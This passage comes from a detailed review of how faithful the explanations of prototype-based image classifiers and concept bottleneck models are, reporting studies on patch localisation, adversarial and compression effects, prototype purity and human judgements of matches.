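| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 82.5 | 70.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |

All figures are percentages, and all four networks use a ResNet-34 backbone. The shift is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers.

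ProtoPNet's loss is large partly because its similarity score changes so steeply with distance near an exact match. For the sparrow's head, with a similarity of 3.954, a loss of 23.7 per cent corresponds to a rise in squared distance from 0.02 to about 0.05. TesNet, a variant that projects patches onto the prototype's direction instead of measuring distances, lost far less with the same backbone, and Sacha and colleagues suspect that its similarity function is the main reason. The receptive field seems to matter too, since ProtoPNet lost only 7.0 per cent with VGG-16 in place of ResNet-34.

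The benchmark shows that pixels outside the box can change the score, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary background contributes, because the procedure searches for the most damaging changes. On the other hand, the benchmark's boxes were larger than ProtoPNet's own. They enclosed everything above the 90th percentile instead of the 95th, so the procedure had fewer pixels to alter.

Changes to training can remove most of the effect. Sacha and colleagues passed each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalised any difference between the two similarity maps. They also masked random rectangles in half of the training images. ProtoPNet's loss fell from 23.7 to 1.7 per cent, while its accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76.5 per cent. The second pass lengthened training by about 40 per cent. ProtoPool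 hardly improved, and its loss was still 8.4 per cent after the same training.

### Blacking out the pixels that matter most

In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested whether highlighting methods find the pixels that produce a similarity score. They blackened the pixels that a method ranked highest, up to 2 per cent of the image, and measured how much of the score remained at the same grid cell. If the method had found the right pixels, the score should drop to a small fraction of its original value.

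For ProtoTree on birds, removing the pixels chosen by the enlarged map, the official highlighting, left an average of 95 per cent of the score. Removing random pixels left 98 per cent, so the map was barely better than chance. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which passes the score back through the layers and divides it among the pixels, left 65 per cent. The gap between the map and PRP was smaller for ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, where the map left 71 per cent and PRP left 61, compared with 93 for random pixels. The photographs used for ProtoPNet were cropped to the bird, so the chosen pixels were more likely to fall on it.

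The same test indicates how concentrated the evidence is. When PRP chose the pixels, blackening about 2 per cent of the image removed more than 80 per cent of the score for ProtoPNet's prototypes with ResNet-50. Doing the same with VGG-19, or with ProtoTree, took about 7 per cent. Although a ResNet-50 cell can draw on the whole image, most of its score may depend on a small region. This is compatible with the previous benchmark, since a score can depend on the head and still change with the background.

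Xu-Darme and colleagues then counted the highlighted patches that appeared to show background, meaning that less than 5 per cent of their area was on the bird. These made up 51.9 per cent of ProtoTree's patches on test images with the enlarged map, but only 0.5 per cent with PRP. A bad box can make a network look worse than it is, as well as better. In one illustration, the official boxes make it look as if the network compared only tree branches, when it had also used the bird. The researchers call this "a false sense of bias".

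How much worse depends on which highlighting method is right. A third method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, put 14.5 per cent of ProtoTree's patches on the background, far more than PRP did. Carmichael and colleagues also tested the methods by starting from random noise and restoring an image's pixels in the order of importance each method gave, to see how quickly the similarity score came back. PRP's order restored the score faster than the enlarged map's on a ResNet-18 network, but more slowly on a ResNet-50.

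### Does a prototype stay on one part?

A box that is slightly off could still be useful if it always landed on the same part of the bird. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) based two scores on this idea, using the 15 body parts annotators had marked in the bird photographs. They centred a 72-by-72-pixel box on the highest point of the enlarged map and noted which parts fell inside.

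- The *consistency score* is the percentage of prototypes for which some single part falls inside the box in at least 80 per cent of the test images of the prototype's class.
- The *stability score* is the percentage of cases in which the box contains the same set of parts after random noise has altered the image, averaged over the prototypes.

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 across five backbones, so at least two thirds of its prototypes did not consistently match the same part. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo matched the wing in some photographs and the belly or feet in others. ProtoPNet's stability ranged from 53.8 to 60.4. ProtoTree scored lower on both measures, while TesNet reached a consistency of 46.8 to 63.1.

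These scores depend on how the patch is drawn as well as on the prototypes. Carmichael and colleagues computed consistency twice for the same VGG-16 network, and got 44.1 with the enlarged map but 69.5 with a map based on receptive fields. With ResNet-50, consistency fell from 53.5 to 47.9. The threshold is also strict, because it applies to all the test images of a class, including those where the part is hidden. A prototype that found the legs whenever they were visible would fail if grass covered them in a quarter of the photographs. But hidden legs and misplaced boxes are unlikely to explain a consistency as low as 15.1.

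Huang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to deep layers losing information about position. They trained the final grid to match the pattern of similarities between locations in an early layer, where each cell depends on few pixels. Together with other changes, this raised consistency to 70.6 with ResNet-34. But their network omits projection, so its prototypes no longer coincide with real training patches.

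### Narrower patches and better drawings

PixPNet, the network that Carmichael and colleagues propose, takes its patches from an earlier layer of the backbone, where receptive fields are smaller. To draw the highlight, it assigns each grid cell's score to all the pixels in that cell's calculated receptive field and keeps the highest score where fields overlap.

Accuracy falls somewhat as the receptive field narrows. On uncropped bird images, PixPNet with VGG-16 scored 79.8 per cent when the average field covered 52.5 per cent of the image. Taking the patches from one stage earlier in the network cut the field to 15.7 per cent and accuracy to 76.4 per cent. The narrowest version, built on VGG-11, had an average field of 8.3 per cent, about the area of a square 65 pixels wide, and scored 72.9 per cent. The most accurate version scored 81.8 per cent, but its average field was 100 per cent. That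 version is an odd one to count among networks that truly localise to image parts, because each of its patches can depend on the whole image.

Even a narrow field guarantees only that nothing outside it affected the score. Which pixels inside it mattered remains unknown.

Some designs keep the wide receptive fields and improve the picture instead. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation, which outlines the regions of an image, to tie each prototype's picture to one object part. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a network whose concept activations are exact sums of contributions from individual pixels. The weights in that sum depend on the image, though, so a pixel that contributes nothing itself can still change what the others contribute. For named concepts, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) checks whether the best match for a concept lies inside the box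 that marks it.

### Leakage between parts in a transformer

Stopping at an earlier layer doesn't help much in a vision transformer, because attention lets every token use information from every other token, starting at the first layer. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much existing networks depend on this exchange. They ran each region that a network's explanation highlights through the transformer separately, with all other patches removed. The network then classified the bird from these separate results. In a second version, they first retrained the last layers under the same restriction.

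| Network | Accuracy with full attention | Each region alone | Alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

SOP, which already processes groups of patches separately, lost little accuracy, so the procedure does not inevitably cause a large drop. PDiscoFormer, which divides the object into larger parts, recovered nearly all its accuracy with retraining. ProtoViT's accuracy fell sharply, partly because its highlighted regions cover only 16 per cent of the image on average. When the researchers gave it larger parts, the retrained version reached 44.8 per cent, still far below 82.5. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against treating the size of a drop as the share of the decision that comes from leakage, since isolated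 fragments also differ from anything the networks saw in training.

In a simpler test that avoids fragments, the researchers painted over one part with the image's average colour and left the rest of the photograph alone. The evidence attributed to the painted-over part was still 83.7 per cent of its original value in ProtoPNet and 82.5 per cent in ProtoViT. A blank patch has no beak or feathers to match, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

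### Isolated parts and the swap test

IsoPartFormer, their own network, prevents the exchange. It first separates the object from the background and divides it into six parts, without using part labels. Each part then passes through the transformer alone, and the network compares the result with a learned prototype for that part and class:

points for part k = s · wₖ · (cosine similarity − 1)

Here, s is a learned scale and wₖ is the part's share of the object's area. The amount subtracted is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. Some evidence depends on two parts together, so the network also processes each of the 15 pairs jointly and assigns the points to the pair. The class score is the sum of all these points.

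To check the isolation, Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of an image with the same part from an image of another class, such as one bird's head with another's. They tested collections of birds, aircraft, cars, flowers, pets and dogs. The points for the replaced part favoured the original class in at most 0.5 per cent of cases and the class the new part came from in 57 to 80 per cent. The points for the other parts hardly changed.

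The 0.5 per cent follows almost directly from the design, because nothing of the original image remains in the swapped part and a random guess among 200 bird species would also be right 0.5 per cent of the time. A comparison with a second version of the network, identical except for full attention, is more informative. In 1,040 swaps between birds, the swapped part in the full-attention version favoured the original species 86 per cent of the time and the donor's species 11 per cent, compared with 3 and 65 per cent in the isolated network. With full attention, the points for a "head" mostly depended on the bird around it, even when the head came from another species.

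Isolation lowers this network's accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points compared with the full-attention version. With the larger of two backbones, accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.9 per cent on birds, from 94.6 to 91.5 on aircraft and from 95.0 to 93.3 on cars. An ordinary classifier that uses the same backbone but gives no explanations scored 92.1, 93.3 and 95.1. The whole system also needs about 3.5 times as much computation as one pass through that backbone.

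The guarantee applies only after the network has cropped the image and chosen the parts, and the network uses the whole image for both steps. The background can therefore still affect which region is treated as the head, even though it can't add to the head's score afterwards. When the researchers pasted in a background from another photograph but kept the original crop and parts, the isolated network's label never changed. When the network chose the crop and parts again, the label changed in 21.5 per cent of the images, slightly more often than with full attention.

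In a bedroom, where the background is part of the scene, discarding it would be a problem in itself.

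## Does a high similarity score mean that two patches look alike?

Even when a box marks exactly the right pixels, the score measures only how close the two patches are in the latent space. Readers add the assumption that the patches *look* alike.

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that readers cannot assume two patches look alike just because their similarity score is high. They reason that ProtoPNet's pictures can explain a decision only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when a person sees them as similar. Otherwise the person would have to interpret the latent vectors, which come from a backbone that nobody can interpret. They designed an experiment to challenge each direction of this requirement, using ProtoPNets trained on the usual 200 bird species.

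### Crafted noise and compressed photographs

The first experiment tests whether the network can score patches as similar when no person would. It starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and a prototype that matches it in a sensible place, such as a bird's head. An optimisation procedure then alters the pixels in 40 small steps to raise the prototype's similarity score somewhere else, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. No pixel value can change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a person sees no difference. In one published example, the network still names the right species afterwards, but it matches the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had originally received.

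To see how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues took 200 correctly classified photographs and the five best-matching prototypes for each. The procedure moved at least one of the five to a different place in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain noise of this kind, lowered these rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with ResNet-34.

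Crafted noise fools ordinary classifiers too, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result especially surprising. It shows that two patches can get a high similarity score even if they look nothing alike, but not how often this happens in unaltered photographs.

In the second experiment, which involves no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues took the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species out of 200 and compressed them as JPEG files at 20 per cent quality, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. They then trained networks on these and the unchanged photographs of the other species, as might happen if the pictures of some species came from a different source. Three networks scored 80 to 82 per cent when the test photographs of the same 100 species were also compressed, but 45 to 50 per cent on the original test photographs. Only the photographs of those 100 species differed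 between the two tests, so the whole loss fell on them, and their accuracy dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The score sheet doesn't show whether a high similarity score depends on image compression. A compressed photograph gets a high similarity to a prototype of its own species, and the two pictures show, say, similar wings. Without the compression, the wing looks the same to a person, but the score drops sharply. Scores for different prototypes also drop by different proportions, and the best match often changes. The network had learned to use the compression traces, which was reasonable given its training data. The same problem could arise in a collection of room photographs if most of the bedrooms came from one hotel website.

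Strictly, this experiment refutes only the second half of the requirement, that patches which look alike to a person get high scores. But it also makes high scores harder to interpret for anyone reading a score sheet, because even when two patches do look alike, their high score may depend on something a person can't see.

A fairly simple remedy is to give each training image an even chance of being compressed, whatever its species. Accuracy was then about 75 to 77 per cent on the compressed test set and 76 to 78 per cent on the original one. The best prototypes' scores also changed less erratically between the two versions of a photograph, though the problem did not disappear. However, someone has to suspect that compression is the problem before trying this remedy.

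### Why unlike things can share a prototype

Neither experiment explains why closeness in latent space doesn't always match visible likeness. In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta proposes a cause and illustrates it with clip-art pictures of two children. The children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. The network has to tell the happy pictures from the sad ones. A person would want one prototype for the sun and another for the dog.

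ProtoPNet's cluster cost only requires each happy picture to have one patch that lies close to one "happy" prototype in the latent space. If the backbone maps suns and dogs to the same region of that space, a single prototype there satisfies the cost for every happy picture, and the network still labels the pictures correctly. A picture with a dog would then get a high similarity score for a prototype whose illustration shows a sun. This is most likely when the network has few prototypes.

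This is a toy example of what the training goal permits, but Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found something similar in a real network. They trained TesNet on seven groups of animals, including foxes, wolves and domestic cats, with one prototype for each group. It reached about 88 per cent accuracy, yet its prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. The network can label a fox correctly as long as the fox patch is nearer to the fox prototype than to the other six, however near that is and whether or not the two look alike.

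Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that the pressure is much more general. Cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong labels, rewards a network for widening the gaps between classes relative to the spread within each one. Over long training, the features of a class therefore crowd together around their mean, while the class means move apart into a symmetrical arrangement. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. Jia and colleagues apply it to patches. If all the patches of class c end up at the mean μ(c), then every prototype k of that class has to follow them:

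p(c, k) → μ(c) for every k

In a fully collapsed bedroom class, the pillow, the lamp and the carpet would all have the same latent vector. A match with the "pillow" prototype would then show only that the patch came from a bedroom, and ten rows on the score sheet would all repeat the same information.

That is the end point of an idealised process, and trained networks can stop well short of it. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured the distances between prototypes of the same species in a ProtoPNet. Of 9,000 pairs, 63 were identical and the researchers counted another 93 as close enough to be visually similar, less than 2 per cent in total. The network had some redundant prototypes, but its species had not shrunk to single points.

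Jia and colleagues prevent full collapse with a network called AMP. It gives each class up to ten prototypes that must stay at right angles to one another, so they cannot all point at the class mean. Training can switch off unneeded prototypes, and most bird photographs use three. Two further penalties encourage each prototype to respond in one small area and to avoid the areas of the others. With a ResNet-50 backbone, AMP reached 88.4 per cent accuracy on birds, against 84.0 for ProtoPNet. Its consistency score, the share of prototypes that keep to one body part, was 76.8 per cent, against 56.0. Without the right-angle constraint, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2 per cent and its consistency to 65.0.

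These results support keeping prototypes apart. They are weaker evidence of visual likeness, because two prototypes can differ from each other while each matches patches that look nothing like its picture. For a patch f and a prototype direction u, AMP's score is the square of the product u·f times a learned weight. This doesn't measure closeness, because the score grows with the length of f and is the same for f and its opposite, −f.

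### Bird species from car parts

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how far the accuracy of a network that compares patches with prototypes is evidence that the prototypes' pictures show what matters to its classifications. They trained ProtoViT on birds and then replaced its prototypes with patches from photographs of cars.

The researchers tried this in two ways. The simpler one used car photographs in the projection stage, where each prototype normally moves to the nearest training patch. In ProtoViT, a prototype can move only to a patch from its own class, so they gave each car a random bird label. The more careful method started from a trained network, replaced each stored prototype with the closest patch from all the car photographs, and then fine-tuned the network to adjust to the new prototypes. They repeated both procedures with photographs of 13 bird species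 that were not among the 200.

| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Other bird species, careful method | Cars, simple method | Cars, careful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |

The figures are percentage accuracy on the 200 bird species. With the CaiT backbone, car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and did as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. With DeiT-Tiny, the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. The simple method lowered accuracy by 12.5 points on average, and Baniecki and Biecek suggest that this may be why nobody had noticed the effect before.

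On the new score sheets, the strongest evidence for a least auklet, a small seabird, is the resemblance between its eye and a car's headlight, which scores 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes seem to pair black wings with black car doors, or blue plumage with blue paintwork. Some of these pairs look almost reasonable, but people often see a reason for a match when they expect one.

One possible reason car parts can identify birds is that prototypes can work as landmarks. A walker who knows the distances to enough church towers can work out a position on the map, whatever the towers look like. The DeiT-Small version of ProtoViT compares a photograph with 2,000 stored prototypes. Those similarities can determine where the photograph's patches lie in the latent space, whatever the prototypes depict, and the final weights can turn that position into a species. The careful method also picks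 the car patches nearest to the old prototypes, so some prototypes may hardly have moved.

Accuracy therefore cannot certify the pictures. A network can score within two points of its original accuracy with illustrations that no birdwatcher would accept.

Someone with full access to the network inserted the car patches on purpose, so the experiment does not show that normal training produces such prototypes. The ordinary procedure would have kept them out, because it takes each prototype from a photograph of the right species. Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable and not interpretable. The substitution can't establish this, since a network that can work with bad prototypes may still have learned good ones. Checking whether it has requires examining the matches themselves.

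### Colour, shape or texture

Even when two matched patches look alike, the reason for their high similarity score can be unclear. If the beaks of two white pelicans match, the score may come from the orange colour, the long shape or the white feathers next to the beak. The pictures are consistent with all three explanations, which predict different scores for another bird.

Nauta and colleagues test which visual attributes a similarity score depends on by altering one attribute of a photograph at a time. They shift the hue, reduce the saturation or the contrast, distort the shapes by displacing pixels along a wave, or smooth away the texture with a denoising filter. They set the strength of each alteration so that all five move the training images equally far in the latent space on average. An attribute's importance for one match is the similarity score before the alteration minus the score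 at the same place in the image after it.

For a prototype as a whole, they average these differences over the training images, weighting each image by its original similarity score. Suppose a prototype scores 4 on an image that contains its part, and 3 after a change of hue. On an image without the part, it scores 0.2 before and after the change. The importance of hue would be 0.5 with a plain average, but it is 0.95 with the weighted one because the image without the part gets little weight.

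Some prototypes match patches on features that a person would not guess from looking at them. One prototype shows a green patch from a spotted catbird, but it depended on texture, contrast and shape, which fits the bird's spots. Hue mattered little, and the prototype also matched a patch of a different colour on another species. Another prototype seemed to show webbed feet but depended mostly on hue, and its best matches in other species were birds with red feet. A third seemed to show a red eye, but its matches included black-eyed birds with light and dark stripes around the eye.

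A single prototype can match different images for different reasons. Nauta and colleagues describe a case where shape matters most overall, but some photographs score highly because of their hue, texture or contrast. Captioning the prototype "matches by shape" would be wrong for those photographs.

The method's scores can't be checked against a ground truth, because nobody knows independently what a prototype responds to. Nauta and colleagues compared the importance scores from the training images with those from the test images, using the best matches, as in the cases above. They report no significant difference, but their p-values are tiny, which would ordinarily indicate a significant difference. Even if the two sets agreed, that would show only that the scores are repeatable, not that they are correct. The alterations also overlap, because smoothing a bird's texture can soften its outline.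 Finally, readers cannot tell from a high hue score which hue the prototype needs.

### Two views of one patch

Three later designs try to build the remedy into the network. PIP-Net aims at the cause in the sun-and-dog example, the use of class labels to decide which patches belong together. Before it sees any labels, it learns from pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. At each grid position, a softmax turns the network's output into shares that add up to 1 across all the prototypes. If z′ and z″ are the lists of shares for the same patch in the two copies, the penalty for that patch is

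alignment loss = −log(z′ · z″)

With three prototypes, two copies that both give (1, 0, 0) have a product of 1 and a loss of 0. If both give (0.5, 0.5, 0), the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the copies have identical values. The loss therefore pushes the network to assign both copies to a single prototype. Assigning every patch in every photograph to the same prototype would also bring the loss to 0, so a second penalty applies when a prototype appears nowhere in a batch of images.

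Nothing in this stage rewards the network for merging a sun and a dog, because they are never two copies of one patch. What counts as alike depends on how the copies are altered, and Nauta chose alterations that leave the two copies looking similar to people. The network is then trained with labels, and the alignment loss still applies.

To test the result, Nauta took the ten patches that scored highest for each prototype and calculated how often they contained the same annotated body part. This share, the prototype's *purity*, averaged 0.46 on test images for ProtoPNet, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree. PIP-Net reached 0.65 with a ResNet backbone, the type the other networks used, and 0.93 with the newer ConvNeXt. Its accuracy on birds was 82.0 per cent with ResNet and 84.3 per cent with ConvNeXt. A ConvNeXt version trained on 158 ImageNet categories had a purity of 92 per cent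 by a slightly different measure. But its accuracy was 85 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for an ordinary network.

After the first stage of training, which uses no labels, purity was only 0.29 with ResNet and 0.60 with ConvNeXt. Training with labels then more than doubled the ResNet figure and raised the ConvNeXt figure by half. This fits badly with the explanation that labels cause mixed prototypes. Labels may do so when nothing else constrains the training, but here they seem to have helped sort the patches into parts.

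Purity also differs slightly from likeness because it measures whether patches show the same part, so a black wing and a white wing count as a match. A prototype for anything bright blue gets a low purity even though its patches look alike.

PIP-Net should also give scores near zero when an image contains nothing familiar. Nauta set thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of pet photographs as familiar. With these thresholds, a network trained on pets accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs and 12.9 per cent of bird photographs. Baniecki and Biecek got a much worse result with PIP-Nets trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays, which accepted about 65 per cent of bird photographs. These networks had two classes instead of 37, but they should still have rejected the bird photographs, which don't look like the images they were trained on.

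### Several pictures for one prototype

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives the reader more pictures of each prototype but leaves them to work out what a match means. In its method, ProtoConcepts, each prototype is a ball in the latent space instead of a point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so any training patch inside it is an equally good illustration. One loss term draws several prototypes of the correct class towards each image, which helps to fill the balls, and another keeps the balls small. The method has no projection step, and it deletes any ball that ends up empty.

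The radius of the balls affects how many prototypes are kept and how accurate the model is. When Ma and colleagues added the design to ProtoPool with a starting radius of 4.0, only 61 prototypes had anything inside their balls, and accuracy was 81.5 per cent after the empty ones were deleted. A starting radius of 4.5 left 188 prototypes and an accuracy of 85.2 per cent, close to the original ProtoPool's 85.5. But balls that are too large would take in patches with little in common.

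The extra pictures can correct a mistaken reading. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet shows one prototype with a red throat, which suggests that the network responds to red throats. The corresponding ProtoConcepts prototype comes with several pictures, some with red throats and others with grey. All of them show a grey head and a change of colour between head and breast. The two networks were trained separately, so the ProtoConcepts pictures can't establish what ProtoPNet was responding to, but they show how easily a single picture suggests too narrow a reading.

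Ma and colleagues also tested whether the pictures help people. Participants saw a bird and the best-matching prototypes for the two species the network rated most likely, without the probabilities, and had to say which one it had chosen. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, a clear but modest improvement when guessing would give 50 per cent. Showing more pictures does not make the patches in a ball look alike, but if a ball held both suns and dogs, the pictures would show both.

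### Separate scores for colour and shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) splits the network into two branches so that colour gets its own score. One branch receives a greyscale copy of the photograph and can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other receives a very small colour copy and processes each pixel separately, so it cannot detect shapes.

Each branch produces a map of scores between 0 and 1 for every part of every class, such as the head of one species. The network multiplies the two maps position by position, keeps the highest product for each part, and averages these over the parts to get the class score. A head with the right shape and the wrong colour might score 0.9 in the grey branch and 0.2 in the colour branch, for a product of 0.18. The right colour elsewhere on the bird would not help, because both scores must be high at the same position.

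A further loss trains the grey branch to classify as well as it can by itself, so that the model does not rely on colour where shape and texture would be enough. Another loss uses the output of a separate part-finding network to tie the first prototype of every species to the same body part, the second to another part, and so on. For each part, the explanation shows grey patches, a bar of matching colours and a few full-colour patches.

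The colour bar shows which colours match the prototype, which the importance scores of Nauta and colleagues did not. The separation of colour from shape and texture is also part of the computation, so it does not depend on altered photographs. However, it is incomplete, because shape and texture still share one score and brightness reaches both branches, so a black head and a white head differ in the grey branch too.

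Pach and colleagues report that LucidPPN is about as accurate as other prototype networks, and they find that colour is unimportant for telling car models apart. In their user study, people identified the correct class more often with LucidPPN's explanations than with PIP-Net's.

### How people judge the matches

The most direct way to find out whether high-scoring patches look alike is to show them to people. Davoodi and colleagues did this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared six prototype networks with ResNet-18 backbones on birds, cars and the seven groups of animals. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and hidden check questions caught careless answers.

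In one task, the workers saw two prototypes from different networks and chose the better one, both or neither. A prototype was good if it marked only an identifying part of the subject. In another task, they saw two matches, each pairing a prototype with the region it had matched in a new photograph, and chose the match whose two regions were closer in concept, both or neither. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, so the networks relied on these matches.

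| Network | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 |

All figures are percentages. SPARROW is a variant of ProtoPNet whose training is meant to make the prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. The workers rejected more than half of the matches for every network. A clear prototype did not guarantee a good match. ProtoTree is the plainest example, since nearly nine in ten of its prototypes were acceptable but only about a third of its matches were similar.

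Workers may have rejected some matches because of how the patches were drawn. Davoodi and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's rectangle with an outline around the strongest part of the heatmap, which avoids enclosing unrelated pixels. But the outline can still miss the pixels that produced the score, and the workers could judge only what it enclosed. Choosing between two matches may also have made the weaker one look worse than it would have alone. Both effects would have to be large to raise the 40 per cent to a comfortable majority.

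In the same study, however, workers did well when they saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph, each with a class number and a confidence level, and guessed which class the network had chosen. For ProtoPNet they were right 96.0 per cent of the time, far above the 51.5 per cent in Ma and colleagues' study. The class numbers probably account for most of the difference, because a worker who sees the same number beside most of the strong matches can give the right answer without looking at the images.

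## Do classifiers built on named objects use the objects they name?

When a classifier's concepts are words instead of pictures, nobody has to judge whether two patches look alike, and the meaning of a word like "bowl" is clear. But the network still has to compute a number for "bowl", and that number may be based on something other than a bowl.

### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design and gave it the name it now has. It works in two steps:

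ŷ = f(g(x))

The concept predictor g turns the image x into one number per concept. The label predictor f then computes the class ŷ using only those numbers. In the bird version, g is a standard image network with its last layer resized to 112 outputs, one for each attribute, such as a wing colour or beak shape. f is a single linear layer, so it computes a weighted sum, as the other score sheets do. A second version grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs.

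There are three ways to train the two steps. An *independent* model trains f on the true concept labels and g separately. A *sequential* model trains g first and then trains f on its outputs. A *joint* model trains both at once, with a setting that balances errors in the concepts against errors in the label. On bird photographs, the independent model misclassified 24.0 per cent, the sequential model 24.3 per cent and the joint model 19.9 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for a similar network trained without concepts. The three concept-based models got only about 3 per cent of the individual concepts wrong.

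The design also lets a person overwrite a concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the X-ray, she can correct the value, and f recomputes the grade. On a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts per X-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. This shows that f uses the concept values, but it doesn't show how g arrived at them.

Since g usually works from one encoding of the whole image, the output for "bowl" can depend on a spoon, a table or the general look of a kitchen. If these usually appear alongside bowls, the output will usually be right.

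Training on the bird labels even encourages this. Because the original annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If annotators had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even if its wings were out of sight. A classifier can therefore predict these labels most reliably by recognising the species.

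*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compares the species-wide labels with the annotators' original judgements and finds that they agree for only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Concept bottleneck models match the species-wide labels about 95 per cent of the time. Annotator error may explain some of that gap, since only one person labelled each photograph, but agreement between the labels and the judgements rises only to 84 per cent for the judgements annotators were most sure of. Much of the models' concept accuracy probably comes from recognising the species and reporting what it typically looks like.

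### Cutting out the objects first

The model in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, called OCB, works in four steps:

1. A ready-made detector proposes boxes that may contain objects. With Mask R-CNN as the detector, OCB discards boxes that cover less than 1 per cent or more than 85 per cent of the image, and those with a certainty below 0.2. If two boxes overlap too much, it keeps the more certain one. It also limits the total number of boxes.
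2. OCB cuts out each remaining box and enlarges it. A second ready-made system, SpLiCE, describes each cut-out with a few weighted words from a large vocabulary. SpLiCE relies on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. It also describes the whole image.
3. OCB combines the descriptions into one list. Suppose "cat" has a value of 0.3 for the whole image and 0.8 and 0.7 for two cut-outs. The maximum is 0.8, the sum is 1.8 and the count of non-zero values is 3.
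4. A linear layer computes the class from the combined list. This is the only part that needs training.

To test the model, the researchers built COCOLogic from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Logical rules sort the photographs into ten classes. For example, a photograph belongs to "Pair of Pets" if it shows exactly two of the categories cat, dog and bird. A cat and a bird qualify, but a cat alone or all three animals together do not. Two cats don't qualify either, because they belong to one category.

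The classifier therefore has to determine how many kinds of pet are in the picture, not just whether there are any. Even with perfect detection, this is hard to do with a weighted sum. If each category present adds one point, a cat gets 1, a cat and a bird get 2, and all three animals get 3. The class should score highest at 2, but a sum with equal weights can only rise or fall steadily as categories are added. The class can still be chosen at 2 if other classes score higher at 1 and 3. Counting animals instead of categories makes the task harder, because two cats then get the same total as a cat and a bird.

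| Model | COCOLogic | SUN397 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 58.8 | 74.8 |
| Whole image, more concepts allowed | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| OCB with SAM | 62.4 | 75.1 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 68.8 | 75.3 |

Using cut-out objects raised accuracy on COCOLogic by ten percentage points with Mask R-CNN, but this detector had been trained on COCO, whose object labels also define COCOLogic's ten classes. With SAM, a general-purpose tool for outlining objects in images, the gain over the stronger whole-image model was only 2.4 points. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the model learned to recognise a pair of pets, because only 56 of the 24,493 photographs belong to that class.

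Explicit counts did not help on COCOLogic. With three cut-outs, the count gave 62 per cent, while the sum and the maximum both gave nearly 69. The researchers suggest that the linear layer overfitted to the counts. Judging from the "Pair of Pets" arithmetic, counts may also have failed to help because several of the rules depend on categories and none on the number of animals or vehicles. Counts were most useful on PASCAL-VOC, where the task is to list the objects present.

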